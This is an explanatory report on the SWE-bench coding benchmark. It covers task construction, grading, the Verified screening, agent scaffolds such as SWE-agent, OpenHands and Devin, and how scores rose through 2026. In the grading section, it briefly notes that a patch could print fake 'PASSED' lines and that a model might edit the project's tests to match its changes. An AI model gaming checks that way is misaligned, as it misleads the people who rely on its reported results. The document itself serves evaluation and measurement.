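# Autonomous coding agents on SWE-bench: what the scores measure, how they are checked, and how the agents fail

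## How a GitHub issue becomes a benchmark task

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems fix problems in real software. Each task gives the system the code of an existing program and a problem report filed about it. The system edits the code, and a grading program then runs tests that the system has not seen. If the tests pass, the task counts as solved. The systems tested today are usually coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark and reported that Claude 2, the best of the models first tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Because the two scores come from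 different sets of tasks, they show only the general direction of change.

The tasks are built from the records that open-source programmers ordinarily keep, mostly on the hosting site GitHub. A repository is a folder that holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a new feature. A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove from the code and which to add. A pull request is a developer's proposal to change the repository; the project's maintainers review it and, if they accept it, merge it. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and checks that it produces the expected result.

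### From pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with the most downloaded Python packages and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 repositories, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system sympy. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have more tests.

A pull request became a candidate task only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved at least one issue, and it changed the project's test files. Phrases such as "fixes #24" in the pull request identified the issue. The test-file condition makes automatic grading possible, since a developer who changes the tests while fixing a bug has probably written a test for that bug. These conditions left 11,407 candidates.

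A script then split each pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch, the developers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution. The issue's title and body became the problem statement, and the task's code is the repository as it stood just before the fix. Jimenez and colleagues left out comments written after work on the fix had begun, because they could reveal the solution.

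What remained was to check that each candidate worked when somebody ran it. For every one, Jimenez and colleagues did the following:

1. They installed the old version of the code in an environment of its own.
2. They applied the test patch, ran the test files it touches, and recorded which tests passed.
3. They applied the gold patch, ran the same files again, and recorded the results again.

The fail-to-pass tests, which failed in the first run and passed in the second, show whether a change fixes the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, show whether a change breaks something that used to work. A candidate dropped out if any step failed, if it had no fail-to-pass test, or if the first run produced errors about missing names. Such errors are a sign that the tests call a function that exists only in the gold patch, under a name nobody could guess from the issue.

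About one candidate in five passed the filters, leaving the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench. Django supplied 850 of them. The median task has an issue of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files. Its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, and it has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A few tasks are far larger, with the longest gold patch running to 5,888 lines.

### The grading rule

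The grader repeats the procedure with the agent's patch in place of the gold patch. It resets the repository, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, runs the test files, and reads the result of each test from the log. A task counts as solved if and only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. Under the 2023 rule, a test missing from the log counts as failed. If the agent's patch does not apply, the grader tries a simple automatic repair and returns a zero if that also fails.

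SWE-bench gives no partial credit. An agent that passes eight of nine fail-to-pass tests scores zero on the task, the same as an agent that submits nothing. The resolve rate, the number that companies and leaderboards publish, is the share of tasks solved.

SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the current grading code, which has a label for partial success but marks a task "resolved" only on full success. Unlike the original code, it does not count a skipped pass-to-pass test against the patch, though it still counts a skipped fail-to-pass test. It also compares the log with the exit status of the test command, because a patch could print fake "PASSED" lines.

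The agent sees the issue text and the repository, including the project's existing tests. It does not see the test patch, the gold patch or the pull request discussion. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the group runs the benchmark. Its prompt contains the issue, the available tools, a limit on how much text the model may process and an instruction not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a method and update the project's tests to match. Even if the code were sound, it would fail because the grader uses the original tests.

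### A worked example: django-11099

Django checks new usernames with two small components, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any alphabet. Before the fix, both used this regular expression, a pattern that a text must match:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the text. The square brackets list the permitted characters: letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks. The plus sign after the brackets means "one or more of these", and `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username followed by a newline counted as valid.

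Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported this on Django's own bug tracker and suggested a remedy, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, where `\A` and `\Z` stand for the absolute start and end of the text. A developer working on the ticket then checked that `^` and `\A` behave identically in these two components, and kept `^`. The gold patch thus makes the same small change twice, in a single file:

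```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The tests give each validator a list of good names and a list of bad ones, and they pass only if every bad name raises an error. Before the fix, the bad names in Django's *test_validators.py* include some with apostrophes and spaces but none with a line break. The later version adds "trailingnewline", followed by a newline, to each validator's list of bad names. The old code accepts that name, so `test_ascii_validator` and `test_unicode_validator` fail until the gold patch is applied. The file also tests other things, such as minimum password length, and any of those tests that passed before the fix must still pass.

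*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent at work on this bug. It located the file, recognised the quirk of `$`, and changed both lines to Grosse's version with `\A` and `\Z`. It then used a short script to confirm that both components rejected a trailing newline, and submitted its patch without running Django's own tests. The patch is worded differently from the gold patch, but the grader does not compare their text. Because the two behave the same way, the agent's patch passes both username tests.

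If an agent corrected only the ASCII component, one username test would pass and the other would fail, so the grader would mark the task unsolved. A patch that deleted the line break and accepted the rest of the name would fail both tests, because both require an error.

Grosse's report contains nearly the whole answer, and the agent can read it. Aleithan and colleagues criticised such cases as "solution leak". Brand and Denain (2025) disagree in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. That is a fair defence of the benchmark's realism, but a task like this one still demands little more than finding a file and editing two lines.

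### How OpenAI screened the tasks

Many of the original tasks were unfair to the agent. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), an issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its arguments. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request, so an agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of passing.

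OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 software developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. For each task, three developers independently rated two things from 0 to 3: how badly the issue was underspecified, and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one reviewer on either question was enough to remove a task. The reviewers could also flag other major problems, and they estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix.

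The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall, which left roughly 540. From these it selected 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and drawing the rest at random. OpenAI says the filter probably removed good tasks as well.

OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified with the same supporting software. Part of that rise could be because Verified has easier tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups. This is what one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty rather than simply removing hard tasks. OpenAI's later audit found that some tasks in Verified still had faulty tests.

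### What Verified contains

Most of the 500 tasks are small. The line counts below come from Brand and Denain. The other counts are for the official dataset and come from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 5 |
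| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | not given |

The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which engineers fixed six of the tasks. Four of these had been estimated to take under 15 minutes, and they actually took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates as a whole.

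Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 231 come from Django, 75 from sympy and one from the web framework Flask. A score on Verified therefore depends heavily on how well an agent handles Django. The five repositories with the most tasks supply 83% of the total. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and 87% of the tasks are bug fixes rather than new features or restructuring.

The gold patch changes only one file in 429 of the 500 tasks, according to *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (Ganhotra, 2025). Brand and Denain attribute the tasks' small size to how they were selected. Merged pull requests that come with tests tend to be small, isolated fixes, and human reviewers then removed issues without a clear scope, including some that an engineer could have solved after asking a question or two.

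Published scores do not always cover all 500 tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Leaving out these tasks usually changes the score only slightly. Epoch AI calculated that excluding its 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Why the scores matter to safety

Companies quote these scores when they release a model, but OpenAI also built Verified to help track whether its models were acquiring dangerous abilities, a procedure it calls the Preparedness Framework. In 2024 it used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached the framework's "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously. In February 2026 it stopped reporting Verified scores, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer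 tasks from Scale AI. It still called tracking and forecasting this kind of ability an important part of the framework.

For that purpose, a score that is too low is also harmful, because it makes a capable model look safe. Unsolvable tasks can lower the score, and so can a weak scaffold, the supporting software around the model. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant files and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

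## How SWE-agent, OpenHands and Devin work

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold that treats part of that text as commands, runs them and returns the results. SWE-agent and OpenHands do this in a loop, and what the company Cognition has published about its agent Devin fits the same pattern:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the issue and a record of the run so far.
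2. The model writes a little reasoning and then a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated copy of the repository and adds the output to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model gives the command to submit, or until the run reaches a limit on cost or steps.
5. The scaffold saves the changes to the code as a patch, which goes to the grader.

Researchers call this design ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model has no memory between calls, so it cannot use anything the scaffold leaves out of the record.

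### One run, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a trajectory, the full record of one run, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fixes a bug in requests, a Python library for communicating with web servers. Every web request includes a method, such as GET. A Python program can store that word as ordinary text or as raw bytes, which Python displays as `b'GET'`. The library converted the bytes to text in a way that kept the `b` and the quotation marks, so the server received the invalid method `b'GET'` and returned "404 Not Found". The issue includes the file name and the faulty line.

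The agent needed ten commands:

1. **Search.** `find_file "sessions.py"` returned two files, and the model chose the one outside the build folder. `open` showed the first 100 of its 671 lines. `search_file "builtin_str"` found the conversion on line 428, and `goto 428` displayed it.
2. **Edit.** `edit 428:428` replaced the line with code that first checks for bytes and decodes them.
3. **Reproduction and test.** `create` and a second `edit` produced a short script that sends a request with `b'GET'`. `python` ran the script, and the server returned code 200, which means success.
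4. **Submission.** `rm` deleted the script, and `submit` ended the run.

Apart from a comment, this is the new code:

```
if isinstance(method, bytes):
    method = method.decode('ascii')
method = builtin_str(method)
```

The patch passed the hidden tests. The gold patch does the same job with the project's existing `to_native_string` helper function, which the agent overlooked.

The agent wrote its script only after the edit, so it never saw the script fail on the old code, and the success code alone could not prove that the script succeeded because of the edit. SWE-agent more often reproduces the bug first. Yang and colleagues counted 156 trajectories that began by creating a file, writing a script in it and running it, against 21 for the next most common opening. From about the fifth command onwards, SWE-agent mostly alternated between editing code and running it. Its successful runs took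 a median of 12 steps and cost a median of $1.21.

### SWE-agent: an interface for a model

Yang and colleagues at Princeton University designed the commands in that run because GPT-4 Turbo performed poorly in an ordinary Linux shell, the text window where a user types commands. In a shell, printing a long file can fill the model's input with thousands of irrelevant lines. Commands that change a file usually print nothing, so the model gets no confirmation that the change worked. Human programmers avoid such problems with specialised code editors, and Yang and colleagues argued that models need an equivalent, which they named the agent-computer interface.

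SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. Its search commands find files by name, or text within one file or a whole folder. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the scaffold shows a request for a narrower query instead of the matches. The edit command replaces a given range of lines with new text, then displays the changed file. To keep the record short, the scaffold reduces all but the last five outputs to a single line each.

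Each edit also has to pass a syntax check by flake8, a program that looks for errors such as wrong indentation or undefined names. If an edit introduces an error, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model the error, the code as it would have looked, and the original. The scaffold rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of 2,294 trajectories. The check can also make editing harder. To remove an argument from a function, the model must remove every use of it first or in the same edit, because flake8 treats any leftover use as an undefined name.

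Yang and colleagues changed or removed parts one at a time (ablation) to find out which mattered, using GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

| Version of the scaffold | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
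| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Old outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, without a worked example | 7.3% |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell, but in that comparison only SWE-agent was given a worked example. When both had the example, SWE-agent solved 54 tasks and the shell 33, a gain of 7 points. The gain was 9 points when neither had it. In each case the interface made a large difference to this model, and the edit command contributed most. The smaller effects are less certain. Six runs of the full system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so a loss of 3 points is probably real, but it is only nine tasks.

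Showing search results one at a time, as many editors for humans do, worked worse than offering no search commands. The model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or context window.

### mini-SWE-agent: only a shell

All of those ablations used one model from 2023. The same team later built mini-SWE-agent to see how much of the interface newer models could do without. According to the team's documentation, its core is about 100 lines of Python. It has no file viewer, special search or edit commands, or syntax check, so the model has to do everything with standard shell commands. SWE-bench uses this scaffold for a separate leaderboard called Bash Only, so that differences in score come from the models.

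Those differences are large. On SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists mini-SWE-agent scores of 9.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 26.0% for gpt-oss-120b, 58.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 74.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A strong model can do well with a bare shell. Only comparisons of the same model in different scaffolds can show whether it would do better with more tools.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects several such comparisons on Verified. *SWE-Serve* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with the model developers' own scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It uses two newer models and its own benchmark of 53 tasks involving the software that runs AI models for users.

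| Model | Benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | Fuller scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 52.8% | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 64.9% | 70.4% (OpenHands), 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 74.2% | 76.2% (developer's own) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

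The advantage of a fuller scaffold shrinks from about 10 points to 2 and then disappears. The figures for Verified come from different sources, which did not always use the same reasoning settings or number of retries, so the scaffold may explain only part of each gap. *SWE-Serve* compared scaffolds within one study, with three runs per scaffold, but it used only 53 tasks, so a gap of 1.9 points is one task and 5.7 points is three. These results give no sign that the strongest models still need a special interface, but they are too few to show that one does harm.

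### OpenHands: actions as code

OpenHands started in 2024 as OpenDevin, an open-source project initially inspired by Devin. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for general computer work, including fixing bugs. The model acts by writing code, whereas SWE-agent adds a short menu of special commands to the shell. An action can be a shell command, a piece of Python or an instruction to a web browser, so the model can combine many operations in one step or write a tool it lacks. OpenHands supplies ready-made functions only for tasks that models find hard to program directly, such as scrolling through and editing files. Its developers adapted these file functions from SWE-agent and another coding tool, Aider.

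A record called the event stream holds every action, output and user message in order. Wang and colleagues include a minimal agent of about 30 lines that shows how the system uses the event stream. At each step, the program turns the stream into a list of messages and sends it to the model. It then checks whether the reply contains a shell command, Python code, a browser action or a signal that the work is finished. If the reply contains none of these, the program treats it as a message to the user.

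OpenHands runs the commands in a sandbox, an isolated Linux system that it creates for each session with a program called Docker. A small server inside the sandbox receives each action, passes it to a shell, a Python session or a browser, and sends back the output. A faulty command can damage the sandbox and the files the user has shared with it, but it should not reach the rest of the user's computer. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes how the developers have since rebuilt the system as four separate software packages and made the sandbox optional.

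### Several attempts and a critic

OpenHands can also attempt a task several times and submit the most promising patch, which it chooses without using the hidden tests. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, reported that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 60.6% of Verified with one attempt and 66.4% with five. In the published procedure, the agent generates several patches, using some randomness in the model's output to make them differ. The system discards patches that fail the project's existing tests or a test written to reproduce the bug. A second model, the critic, then scores the remaining trajectories, and the system submits the patch from the highest-scoring one.

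The developers trained the critic on runs from SWE-Gym, a separate collection of tasks, so that it would not learn from the benchmark itself. For each run they gave the last step a target of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed. They then worked backwards with the rule

`r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1)`

where `r_t` is the target for step `t`. In a successful run of 30 steps, the first step has a target of 0.99 to the power of 29, or about 0.75. In a failed run, every step has a target of 0. By learning to predict these numbers, the critic learns to estimate how likely a run is to end well.

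A critic can only choose among the patches it receives. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this limit by running mini-SWE-agent eight times per task with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. A single attempt solved 67.0% of Verified, and using a set of critics and pairwise comparisons to choose among the eight patches raised this to 76.4%. Perfect choices would have raised it to only 79.0%, because 89% of the tasks still unsolved had no correct patch among the eight.

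Critics that do well on benchmarks may fail elsewhere. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested how often critics rank a successful piece of real work above an unsuccessful one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Critics trained only on benchmark-style data were right 45% to 48% of the time, while a critic trained on real sessions, with the code's later survival as the measure of success, was right 69% of the time.

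### Devin: a closed system

Cognition (2024) introduced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer with its own shell, code editor and web browser. OpenHands has much the same tools, but anyone can read its code. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted by MIT, lists both Devin and its scaffold as closed source. Cognition publishes documentation for users, who can also read a log of Devin's work. For complex tasks, Devin offers to wait for the user's confirmation.

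According to more recent announcements from Cognition, Devin can split a large job into parts and hand them to other Devins, which work at the same time, each in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). It can also repeat a job on a schedule and carry information from one session to the next. Cognition also trains its own models, including SWE-1.6.

Devin must have some kind of planner to divide up work in this way, but outsiders cannot check how it splits a task, which model draws up the plan, how much of the record that model receives, or what happens when a plan fails. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives a resolve rate of 13.86% for the whole system. Outsiders cannot run the kind of ablation on Devin that Yang and colleagues ran on SWE-agent, so they cannot tell how much of that rate came from the planner, the tools or the underlying model.

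### Agentless: a fixed sequence

The loop is not the only way to build such a system. *Agentless* (2024) presents one in which the program always takes the same three steps, and the model only fills in the content of each:

- **Localization** means finding the places in the code that must change. The program shows the model an outline of the repository and asks which files look suspicious, then adds files whose content resembles the issue. The model narrows these down to particular classes, functions or lines.
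- **Repair** consists of asking the model for several different patches to those places.
- **Validation** decides which patch to submit. The model writes several tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program runs them on the old code to select the best one. It then ranks the patches by their results on that test and on the project's existing tests.

*PatchPilot* (2025) distinguishes SWE-agent and OpenHands from Agentless by who does the planning. In SWE-agent and OpenHands the model decides what to do next, while in Agentless the human designers decided the steps in advance. So if every patch fails validation, Agentless cannot go back and look for the bug in another file, as an agent in a loop can.

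In return, the model never has to plan or operate tools, which is useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version of Agentless so that training could concentrate on one skill, writing good patches. Agents with a loop have also adopted the idea of testing and ranking several patches. OpenHands, for example, filters its attempts with tests that come from Agentless.

### How much depends on the scaffold

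A published score measures a model and scaffold together. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, avoided benchmark scores because they also reflect prompts, step limits and spending caps. The best way to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold is to run several models in several scaffolds under the same conditions.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with public weights, using mini-SWE-agent and two other scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The paper's benchmark is a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks.

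| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold made little difference to how many tasks GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved, but both solve nearly all of them, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. On the 51 hardest tasks, the number solved still varied between scaffolds by only one for GLM-5.3, compared with four for Kimi K3 and eleven for Inkling. Extra tools did not always help, since Inkling did worse in Pi than with a bare shell. The scaffold had a clearer effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

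The gaps are larger when a model runs in a scaffold other than its developers' own. *CWM* (2025), which introduces a model for research on code, reports 53.9% on Verified in its developers' set-up, 37.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 36.0% in OpenHands with a limit of 40 turns. This may be because the developers had fitted the model and its usual tools to each other, although the turn limit may also have lowered the OpenHands score.

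Public leaderboards cover many more combinations of model and scaffold, but the comparisons are less controlled. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined submissions to Verified from 2023 to 2025. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Across nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. The choice of scaffold does not explain all of this spread. Three submissions of the software company EPAM's agent, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

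The best scaffold for one model can be a poor one for another. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed leaderboard data in which EPAM's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, an average of 53%. With GPT-4o, the same agent reached only 26%, while two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, reached 38% to 39%.

*ReCreate* (2026) argues that different scaffolds lead the same model to solve different problems. It compared five scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 of the 300 tasks and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by every scaffold. Repeated runs with the same scaffold also solve different tasks, which weakens this evidence. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent solved about 18% of Lite per run, but five runs together solved 31%. The extra 37 tasks in *ReCreate* could therefore be due as much to chance as to the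 scaffolds.

Bulut used a statistical model to estimate each run's ability from the tasks it solved and their difficulty, and to divide the variation in ability between the language model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. The most informative data are 35 runs on Verified in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In these runs, the language model accounts for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the margins are wide, from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold. Across all 166 runs, the scaffold's share rises to 38%, but most models there appear in only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold can hardly be separated.

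A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, supports the smaller figure. It has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal, and many of the models were run with several scaffolds. Across its 143 runs, Bulut attributes 88% of the variation to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the pairing of the two, with much narrower margins of error.

These shares depend on which models are compared. The runs on Verified date from 2023 to 2026 and solve from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks, so differences between models are bound to dominate. The thirty best submissions that Liu and colleagues studied are within 8.8 points of one another. When scores are that close, a scaffold change worth 2 or 3 points can move a model past several competitors.

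## What the three agents have scored since 2024

The published scores of Devin, SWE-agent and OpenHands run from 12.5% in April 2024 to 79.0% in February 2026. Much of that rise comes from better language models, and some comes from a switch to easier sets of tasks.

### The first results, in 2024

In March 2024 Cognition tested Devin on 570 tasks, a random quarter of the 2,294 in the original benchmark. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. It had one run of at most 45 minutes per task, and it received only the issue and the repository, without the project's later history. Cognition published Devin's patches and its grading code, so outsiders can regrade the patches even though they cannot rerun the agent.

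Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* compared Devin's score with two earlier results. The best earlier model had solved 1.96% of the tasks when a separate program chose the files for it, and 4.80% when it was told which files to edit. Cognition concedes in its technical report that neither figure is strictly comparable with Devin's. The earlier models wrote a patch without exploring the repository or running code, while Devin could do both. In one scikit-learn task, Devin copied a faulty line from the issue, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected the line. Devin worked for more than ten minutes on 72% of the tasks it solved, which Cognition interprets as a sign that such corrections helped.

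Cognition also ran Devin on 100 tasks with the hidden tests included in its instructions. Devin solved 23% of the tasks, but no other score on the benchmark comes from an agent that could see the tests.

SWE-agent, which the Princeton team released on 2 April 2024, offers a fairer comparison with Devin. Yang and colleagues reported that it solved 12.5% of all 2,294 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, in one attempt each. Devin's sample of 570 tasks leaves a margin of error of almost 3 points either way, so these results do not show which agent was better. The Princeton team had roughly matched Devin within weeks, using open-source software and a model that anyone could pay to use.

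OpenHands took the lead that autumn. Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, reported 53% on Verified and 41.7% on Lite, both with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October. They had also changed the scaffold so that the model called its tools in a fixed, structured format and could move between folders more easily. They did not measure how much each change contributed.

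According to Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, OpenHands ranked third on the Verified leaderboard by late December 2024 and Anthropic's own scaffold ranked ninth. Both used the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the scaffold mattered.

### The record so far

Some of the later figures come from *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), which examined every entry on the Lite and Verified leaderboards up to July 2025, including those from SWE-agent. The February 2026 figures come from two tables compiled by Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results: *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* and *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*. The February figures are second-hand, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

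| Date | Agent | Model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Devin | not disclosed | 570 from the full set | one | 13.9% |
| April 2024 | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | full set | one | 12.5% |
| 2024 | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | one | 18.0% |
| 2024 | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified | one | 22.4% |
| November 2024 | OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | one | 41.7% |
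| November 2024 | OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | one | 53.0% |
| 2025 | OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | one | 60.6% |
| 2025 | OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | five, critic chooses | 66.4% |
| 2025 | SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Lite | one | 56.7% |
| 2025 | SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | one | 66.6% |
| February 2026 | SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | not given | 78.2% |
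| February 2026 | OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | not given | 79.0% |
| February 2026 | SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Pro | not given | 51.6% |

Princeton's HAL team reruns agents itself. On its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, which covers a sample of 50 Verified tasks, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72%. The run cost about $464, or more than $9 per task, although HAL calculated this without the discount for text the model has already processed.

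### Why the figures do not form one series

With the same model, SWE-agent scored 12.5% on the full set and 22.4% on Verified. OpenHands and the later version of SWE-agent also scored 10 or 11 points higher on Verified than on Lite. The move to Verified may therefore explain part of the nearly fourfold rise from Devin's 13.9% to OpenHands' 53% eight months later. If Devin's score had risen in the same proportion as SWE-agent's, it would have been about 25% on Verified, and the rise to OpenHands' score would be roughly twofold.

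The number of attempts also affects the score. OpenHands scored 66.4% with five attempts, 5.8 points higher than with one. Averaging over several trials, as Anthropic does for its SWE-bench Pro scores, makes a score steadier but does not raise it.

Most of the remaining rise seems to come from the models. SWE-agent rose from 22.4% to 78.2% on Verified as its model changed from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. Its scaffold also changed in those two years, but the February 2026 figures suggest the scaffold was no longer decisive. With Opus 4.5, OpenHands solved 79.0%, SWE-agent 78.2% and the bare-shell mini-SWE-agent 77.8%, a spread of six tasks. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent solved 76.0%, OpenHands 74.6% and mini-SWE-agent 68.4%.

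The same model can have several scores on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 on Verified, according to TechInformed. Vals AI (2026), an independent testing company, measured 76.4% for the model with mini-SWE-agent, while Wizwand lists 77.8% for that pairing. The scores for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 differ more. The leaderboard lists 66.6%, while the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists 72.4% for a version with tools.

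Such gaps can partly reflect differences in spending. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of tasks with the simpler mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The mini-SWE-agent runs took about seven minutes and cost $1.36 per task, compared with less than two minutes and $0.65 with Codex, so the model may have scored lower in Codex because it did less work there.

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text, and retested important models. The models' scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out the older results.

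### Devin after its launch

Devin is not among the 80 systems that Martinez and Franch identified on the Lite and Verified leaderboards. Its 2024 result was therefore not followed by a score on either of these subsets, which most other developers use. Evidence about later versions comes mainly from trials on real work.

Answer.AI, a small research company, published an independent trial, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, in January 2025. Its staff gave Devin 20 tasks and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. The 15% success rate is close to Devin's benchmark score, probably by coincidence. The tasks came from the company's own work, people judged the results without hidden tests, and with only 20 tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

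Cognition's own performance review for 2025 is more favourable, reporting that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. *Devin*, in the product directory gentic.news, repeats the 67% and adds that it applies to "defined tasks". A merge rate is closer to what a customer wants than a resolve rate, but it is easier to raise because customers choose which jobs to hand over and can ask for corrections before they merge. It also excludes jobs that Devin abandons before opening a pull request. The increase could therefore reflect a better agent, customers who have learned which jobs suit it, or both.

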